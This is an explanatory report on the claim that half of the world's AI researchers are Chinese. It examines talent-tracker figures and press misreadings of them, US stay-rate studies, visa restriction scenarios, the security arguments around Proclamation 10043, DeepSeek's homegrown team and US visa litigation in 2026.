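Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has made the best-known version of the claim that half of AI researchers are Chinese. Dao Insights' *50% AI researchers are Chinese* quoted him as saying that "50% of the world’s AI researchers are Chinese" and that the United States would not hold them back. In October 2025, Jason Ma's (2025) Fortune article *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China* reported him as saying that about half of the world's AI researchers are *in* China. A headline in Malaysia's Sarawak Tribune, *China home to 50% of world’s AI researchers*, also placed them in China.

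Huang's 50% figure is close to the tracker's origin share, though he may have had another source. None of the three editions measures nationality, so they can't confirm that half are Chinese citizens. They contradict the claim about location if it refers to top researchers, since 41% of Carnegie's sample works in China. The claim may be closer to the truth if it refers to everyone active in the field, because Digital Science's broader count found more AI researchers in China than in America, Britain and Europe combined.

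The White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025) stated that the United States "still produces a larger share of top AI researchers", ten months after the press had widely reported MacroPolo's figures of 47% for China and 18% for the United States. The statement is wrong for the first degrees of NeurIPS authors as a whole. It would be correct for first degrees among the top 2%, where the United States led China by 28% to 26%, and it might also be correct if "produces" refers to doctorates.

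Small changes of wording can have the same effect. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* repeated The Economist's statement that half of the presenters "began their careers in China", which sounds like a first job but means a first degree. The headline in 凤凰网 put China's origin share of nearly 60% next to the statement that 41% ultimately stayed to work in China. The 41% is a share of all researchers in the world sample, but a reader would naturally take it as the share of Chinese graduates who stayed, which is 69%.

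The same confusion affected reports of Carnegie's claim about Chinese-origin researchers in the United States. The share of Chinese-origin researchers who work in the United States fell from 32% to 21%, but IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) said that it had increased. On Carnegie's restated baseline, the percentage of US-based researchers who had studied in China rose. Both changes are possible because the Chinese-origin group has grown so quickly.

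IANS also reported the 30 to 1 ratio as one researcher moving from the United States to China for every 30 Chinese researchers working in America. But the "1" includes only people with American first degrees, so it leaves out returnees. More than a quarter of Chinese-origin authors with foreign graduate degrees have gone home. The headline of The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) is a better reading, because the ratio is evidence about foreigners rather than returnees.

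In China, social media users shared MacroPolo's 47% figure alongside a chart of where NeurIPS first authors work, and many concluded that Chinese AI had overtaken American AI in every area. *中国AI真的超过美国了吗？* (2026), a commentary on the business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), accepted the trends but rejected that conclusion. It pointed out that the 47% doesn't show where those people work, and that a count of first authors doesn't include all of a country's researchers or measure its overall strength in AI.

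## How to use the figures in arguments about visas, brain drain and security

Arguments over American visa policy often start with the tracker's figures, but they depend on whether Chinese researchers stay after they reach the United States. The tracker can't show this, because each edition records where people are at one moment. Studies that follow people over time have mostly found that about nine in ten stay.

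### Do researchers who come to the United States stay?

The nine-in-ten figure usually comes from CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. For its 2019 report *Keeping Top AI Talent in the United States*, CSET collected the career histories of 2,000 recent AI PhD graduates of American universities. About 90% of the foreign graduates took a job in the United States, and more than 80% stayed for at least five years. The five-year rate was 91% for Chinese graduates and about 75% for Europeans. Of the few graduates of any nationality who left, fewer than one in five went to China.

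The CSET data behind these results run only through 2018, so anyone with a five-year record had graduated by about 2013, well before the visa disputes that began in 2018.

A later CSET study, *The Long-Term Stay Rates of International STEM PhD Graduates* (Corrigan, Dunham and Zwetsloot, 2022), covered many more people, though not AI specifically. It used a government survey of people with American doctorates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). About 50,000 of the 55,000 Chinese citizens who graduated between 2000 and 2015, or 90%, were living in the United States in February 2017. For graduates from countries other than China and India, the rate was 66%. The Chinese rate ranged from 85% to 96% depending on the year of graduation, and most Chinese graduates who left did so straight after their degrees.

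This study determines origin by citizenship, whereas the tracker uses the country of a researcher's first degree. The difference is small for this group. Zwetsloot, Weinstein and Fedasiuk (2021), in *Assessing the Scope of U.S. Visa Restrictions on Chinese Students*, reported that 93% of Chinese citizens who earned American doctorates in 2017 had first degrees from China.

A bigger difficulty is that people who leave are harder to trace. Corrigan and colleagues did not use a newer survey, from 2019, because graduates living abroad had responded less often, which could inflate stay rates. *Trends in U.S. Intention-to-Stay Rates of International Ph.D. Graduates* (Zwetsloot, Feldgoise and Dunham, 2020) uses the plans graduates reported when they finished their degrees. This avoids the tracing problem, but plans can change.

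The best evidence on AI researchers since 2018 is the follow-up to the 2020 edition. That edition's sample included 100 Chinese-origin researchers at US institutions in 2019, and Sheehan and Zhuang looked up where they worked in late 2025. Eighty-seven were still at US institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were at institutions elsewhere. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six were finishing doctorates or in postdoctoral posts.

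With only 100 people, the 95% range for the stay rate runs from about 79% to 92%, so the result is compatible with either no change from CSET's 91% or a noticeable fall. Unlike a graduating class, the group also mixed students with people who already had established careers in 2019, and the latter may have been less likely to move.

None of these studies covers students who never came to the United States. Suppose that 60 of every 100 promising graduates in China once went there and 90% of them stayed, so the United States gained 54 researchers. If only 20 now go and 90% stay, it gains 18. The stay rate is the same, but the United States gains two-thirds fewer researchers. Something like this seems to be happening, since China's retention rate has risen to 69% and Sheehan and Zhuang saw signs that more researchers were staying in China from the start.

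Student visas have fallen too. *Student Visas From China and India Cut in Half Under Trump* (LaChance, 2026) quoted a count of 40,034 visas for Chinese nationals from May to August 2025, the months when the State Department issues most student visas. That was down 34% from 61,075 in 2024. The count comes from the Center for Immigration Studies, a think tank that favours lower immigration. It includes undergraduates and students in every subject, so the drop among future AI researchers could be larger or smaller.

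A few departures can still matter a great deal. One of the ten who went to China is Yang Zhilin, who studied at Tsinghua, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and founded Moonshot AI in China in 2023. Moonshot has raised more than a billion dollars, and many American start-ups now build on Chinese open models, including Moonshot's Kimi series. Yang counts as only one of the hundred people in the stay rate. The returnees also include another founder, two leaders at large technology companies and five professors, and Sheehan and Zhuang described the group as tending to be "very high-impact". But three of the 87 who stayed founded American companies, so the follow-up doesn't show that the best people left.

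### The case for openness

People who want the United States to admit more foreign researchers, or at least to stop deterring them, rely on four premises:

1. Progress in AI depends heavily on a fairly small group of very able researchers.
2. Much of that group in the United States came from abroad.
3. Most of those who come stay for a long time.
4. If the United States turned them away, rivals would gain many of them and American employers could not easily replace them.

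The tracker supports the claim about foreign origins well, since 65% of the researchers working in the United States in Carnegie's 2025 sample earned their first degree elsewhere. The stay-rate studies support the claim that most remain. The claim about a small group is an assumption behind the tracker, and counting conference authors can't test it. Most of the dispute is about what would happen if the United States turned people away.

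MacroPolo tried to put numbers on that in June 2020, when Congress was considering a ban on visas for Chinese graduate students in STEM subjects. It worked through three hypothetical policies with the 2020 edition's data:

- Rescinding the visas of all international students would cost the United States more than three-fifths of its top-tier AI students and nearly a fifth of its top-tier researchers overall.
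- Rescinding only Chinese students' visas would cut the number of those students by 32% and more than triple the number in China.
- Rescinding the visas and immigration status of every Chinese-origin researcher, student or not, would cost the United States 29% of its top-tier researchers and reduce its lead over China by two-thirds.

The last of these is easy to check. American institutions had 59% of top-tier researchers in 2019 and Chinese ones 10.6%, a lead of about 48 points. Losing 29% of 59 means losing about 17 points, which leaves the United States with 42%. If all 17 points go to China, it has 28%, and the lead is 14 points. (Sheehan and Zhuang give the Chinese-origin share of researchers at US institutions as 27%. With that figure the lead would be nearly 17 points, which fits MacroPolo's "two-thirds" better.)

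The effect is large because each researcher who moves both lowers the American total and raises the Chinese one. It also depends on MacroPolo's stated assumption that everyone affected would return to their country of origin. If L is the share who leave and h is the share of leavers who go to China, the remaining lead is 48.4 − 17.1 × L × (1 + h). In Sheehan and Zhuang's follow-up, 10 of the 13 leavers (77%) went to China, which gives a rough estimate of h.

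| Share of Chinese-origin researchers who leave | Share of leavers who go to China | Remaining US lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 48 |
| All | All | 14 |
| All | 77% | 18 |
| Half | 77% | 33 |
| 13%, as in the follow-up | 77% | 44 |

The share of researchers who leave matters much more than where they go. MacroPolo's scenario is the extreme case, which no ordinary visa rule would produce. Corrigan and colleagues found that a majority of Chinese STEM doctoral graduates obtained permanent residency within about six years and that most eventually became citizens, so a visa ban would not remove them.

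MacroPolo's hypotheticals also ignore the people who would replace the lost researchers. American universities and companies would fill some of the empty places with Americans or with people from India or Europe. That would reduce the loss, though CSET's 2019 report found that the number of domestic graduate students in AI-related programmes had not grown since 1990. Expelling one group of researchers would probably also frighten off others, which would increase the loss, and the hypotheticals leave that out too.

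The 2020 exercise is out of date as an illustration of how a large American lead might shrink, because the United States trails China by six points in Carnegie's 2025 sample. If all of the roughly 1,250 Chinese-origin researchers in the United States moved to China, the gap would widen to about 31 points.

Supporters of openness also see a strategic gain in drawing people away from China. The Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint, uses the term "capture effect" to describe how American universities attract able students and laboratories then keep many of them in the country through their most productive years. When the State Department announced plans in 2025 to revoke Chinese students' visas, Helen Toner of CSET told WIRED that anyone trying to help China win at AI would start by disrupting the flow of talent.

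### The security case

Those who favour restrictions worry mainly about what some researchers might pass on to China, whether or not they stay. President Donald Trump (2020) stated this concern officially in *Proclamation 10043* on 29 May 2020. The proclamation accuses Beijing of a wide campaign to acquire American technology, partly to modernise its armed forces, and of using some students as "non-traditional collectors of intellectual property". It singles out postgraduates and postdoctoral researchers with past or present links to the Chinese military, saying that Beijing could exploit or co-opt them. A White House fact sheet described the measure as a way to stop China using graduate students to steal technology.

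The proclamation took effect on 1 June 2020 and has no end date. It bars Chinese citizens from entering the United States on student or exchange visas for graduate study or research if they have studied at, worked for or received money from an organisation that "implements or supports" China's military-civil fusion strategy, its effort to put civilian technology to military use. It exempts undergraduates, permanent residents and people in fields that would not contribute to the strategy.

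In May 2025 the State Department cited the theft of American research to defend its plan to revoke Chinese students' visas, according to the public radio station WUTC (2025). A Fox News opinion piece, *If China targeted our elections, why reward it with 600,000 student visas?* (2026), argued that universities offer "enormous espionage opportunities" and called for major cuts to Chinese student visas.

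Another argument is that a student who learns to train large models at Stanford and then takes a job in Beijing strengthens a rival's workforce without breaking any law. High stay rates are a good reply to this, and Corrigan and colleagues concluded that fears of a "reverse brain drain" were largely unfounded for STEM doctorates. But neither the tracker nor the stay-rate studies measure espionage, and high stay rates do little to answer concerns about it. Someone can pass on unpublished work while living in California for thirty years, and the harm from a single serious leak has little to do with the percentage of graduates who go home.

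The number of people the proclamation affects depends on which organisations officials treat as supporting military-civil fusion, and the government hasn't published a list. Zwetsloot and colleagues assumed that officials would focus on eleven universities, including the "Seven Sons of National Defense", which have long-standing ties to China's defence industry. From the universities' employment reports, they inferred that about 2,850 graduates went straight to further study in the United States in 2019. After allowing for people who had worked or studied elsewhere first, they estimated, with low confidence, that the proclamation would block 3,000 to 5,000 students a year.

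The 3,000 to 5,000 applicants blocked in a year equal 16% to 27% of the roughly 18,700 Chinese students who start American STEM graduate programmes each year. American officials preferred to describe the impact as about 1% of Chinese students, but that figure compares one year's blocked applicants with all 370,000 Chinese students in the country, including undergraduates and people who had arrived years before.

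The estimate also includes students who don't apply because they expect a refusal, so visa records will show fewer students. The State Department revoked more than 1,000 visas in the proclamation's first four months and, by its own statistics, refused 1,964 under it in fiscal year 2021.

The proclamation probably affects top AI researchers less than the 16% to 27% suggests. About three-quarters of the affected students would be starting master's degrees, and only 10% of the Chinese-educated people who earned American doctorates in 2017 came from the eleven universities. Tsinghua, the largest source of top-tier researchers in the 2020 edition, isn't among them, so on this reading the proclamation would not have kept out Yang Zhilin.

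### How each side answers the other

Many critics of broad restrictions accept narrow ones. Nicholas Burns, a former American ambassador to China, told WUTC that the United States should keep out people with connections to Chinese military or intelligence services, but called the plan to revoke visas "not rational". Zwetsloot and colleagues pointed out that a policy can be poorly targeted even if it refuses few people, because its criteria can block harmless students and miss dangerous ones. A university's name is a crude criterion, since some departments at universities outside the eleven do military work, and many students at the Seven Sons may have chosen them simply because they are elite.

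Defenders of vague rules can reply that if the US government published its criteria, the Chinese government could route people around them. Zwetsloot and colleagues accepted that flexibility helps consular staff when the other side keeps changing its tactics. But when the rules are vague, students can't tell whether the rules apply to them, and outsiders can't check whether the policy works.

Security measures also risk driving away researchers who would otherwise stay. Sheehan and Zhuang cite a 2021 survey in which 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the US government had racially profiled them. They add that many of the high-profile prosecutions of Chinese researchers collapsed. A defender of restrictions could answer that the follow-up found most people stayed anyway.

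Damien Ma, who leads the Carnegie count, called in November 2026 for the United States to revoke the proclamation. The count helps show what the country could lose by deterring Chinese researchers, but it can't show how many leaks the proclamation has prevented. Someone who believes it has prevented many could accept every figure in the Carnegie edition and still disagree with Ma.

The Center for Immigration Studies claimed that fewer Chinese students would "greatly benefit American students and our national security". The Chinese state newspaper Global Times replied in *Will fewer Chinese students make the US 'safer'?* (2026) that the centre had offered no evidence of a threat. The newspaper has an obvious interest in the matter, but a fall in visas does not by itself show that security has improved.

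### Researchers who never left China

DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model unsettled markets in January 2025, is the best-known reason to doubt an assumption both sides tend to make, that American visa policy largely determines how many frontier researchers China has. *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI's Talent Base* (Stanford HAI, 2025), by Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston, traces the education and careers of the 223 researchers who wrote the company's five main technical papers. Nearly all had studied or trained in China, and more than half had never left it for education or work. About a quarter had some experience in the United States, and most of those had gone back to China.

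Zegart and Johnston reconstructed these careers from a catalogue of research publications and could have missed a master's degree or an internship abroad that produced no paper, so the share who never left may be somewhat too high. DeepSeek is also a single company, and people chose to study it because it had succeeded.

No American visa rule could have kept knowledge from people who never applied for a visa. According to *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline* (Hsiao, 2026), a July 2026 follow-up similarly concluded that the United States can't close the talent gap through visa curbs or export controls alone, because China now produces frontier researchers at home and is also winning back some who spent years in America.

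The finding is a problem for supporters of openness too, because a more generous visa helps only if people want to come, and a student who can do frontier work in Beijing has less reason to leave. Still, the United States might have kept the quarter of DeepSeek's authors who have American experience. Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* leaves them out when it describes the company's team as "entirely educated in China". Its broader argument, which doesn't depend on that error, is that immigration policy alone can't fix the low social prestige of academic achievement in the United States, or the early ability grouping in schools that shuts many children out of STEM careers. Zegart and Johnston likewise recommend both competing harder for foreign talent and improving STEM education.

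### Where policy stands in late 2026

The Trump administration has tried to tighten several visa rules, and courts have stopped most of the recent attempts. The best known is a $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas, the usual work visa for foreign graduates hired by American companies. In June 2026 Judge Leo Sorokin voided the fee in a case brought by 20 states (CBS News, *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*, 2026). An appeals court refused to restore it in July because the administration had not shown it was likely to prove its legal authority (Mehta, *US Appeals Court Rejects Trump Bid To Reinstate $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee*, 2026). A second federal judge blocked the fee around 1 October (Ramesh, *$100,000 H-1B fee blocked*, 2026).

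Courts have also blocked new restrictions on student internships and a rule that would have limited international students to four years in the country unless they got an extension. Alonso (2026), in *Where Trump's International Student Crackdown Stands Now*, listed both as blocked on 24 November. The four-year limit would have directly affected AI research, because almost all doctoral programmes take longer than that. The Department of Homeland Security said it wanted to stop students from staying indefinitely. That aim conflicts with the worry about training a rival's workforce, since a Chinese graduate who has to leave is more likely to work in China.

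A court victory doesn't necessarily bring applicants back. In April 2026, *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported Stanford findings that the flow of technology experts to the United States was slowing to a trickle. A drop in new arrivals would take time to show up in counts of conference authors, because many of the authors now in the country came years ago.

China has made recruiting foreign scientists a national priority. Over the past two years it has introduced a visa for scientists and offered large research grants, according to The Straits Times. The 30 to 1 ratio suggests few American-educated researchers had taken up these offers by 2025, but some of the schemes were only months old then. The schemes may also be better at attracting researchers from countries other than the United States, and the ratio doesn't count those researchers.
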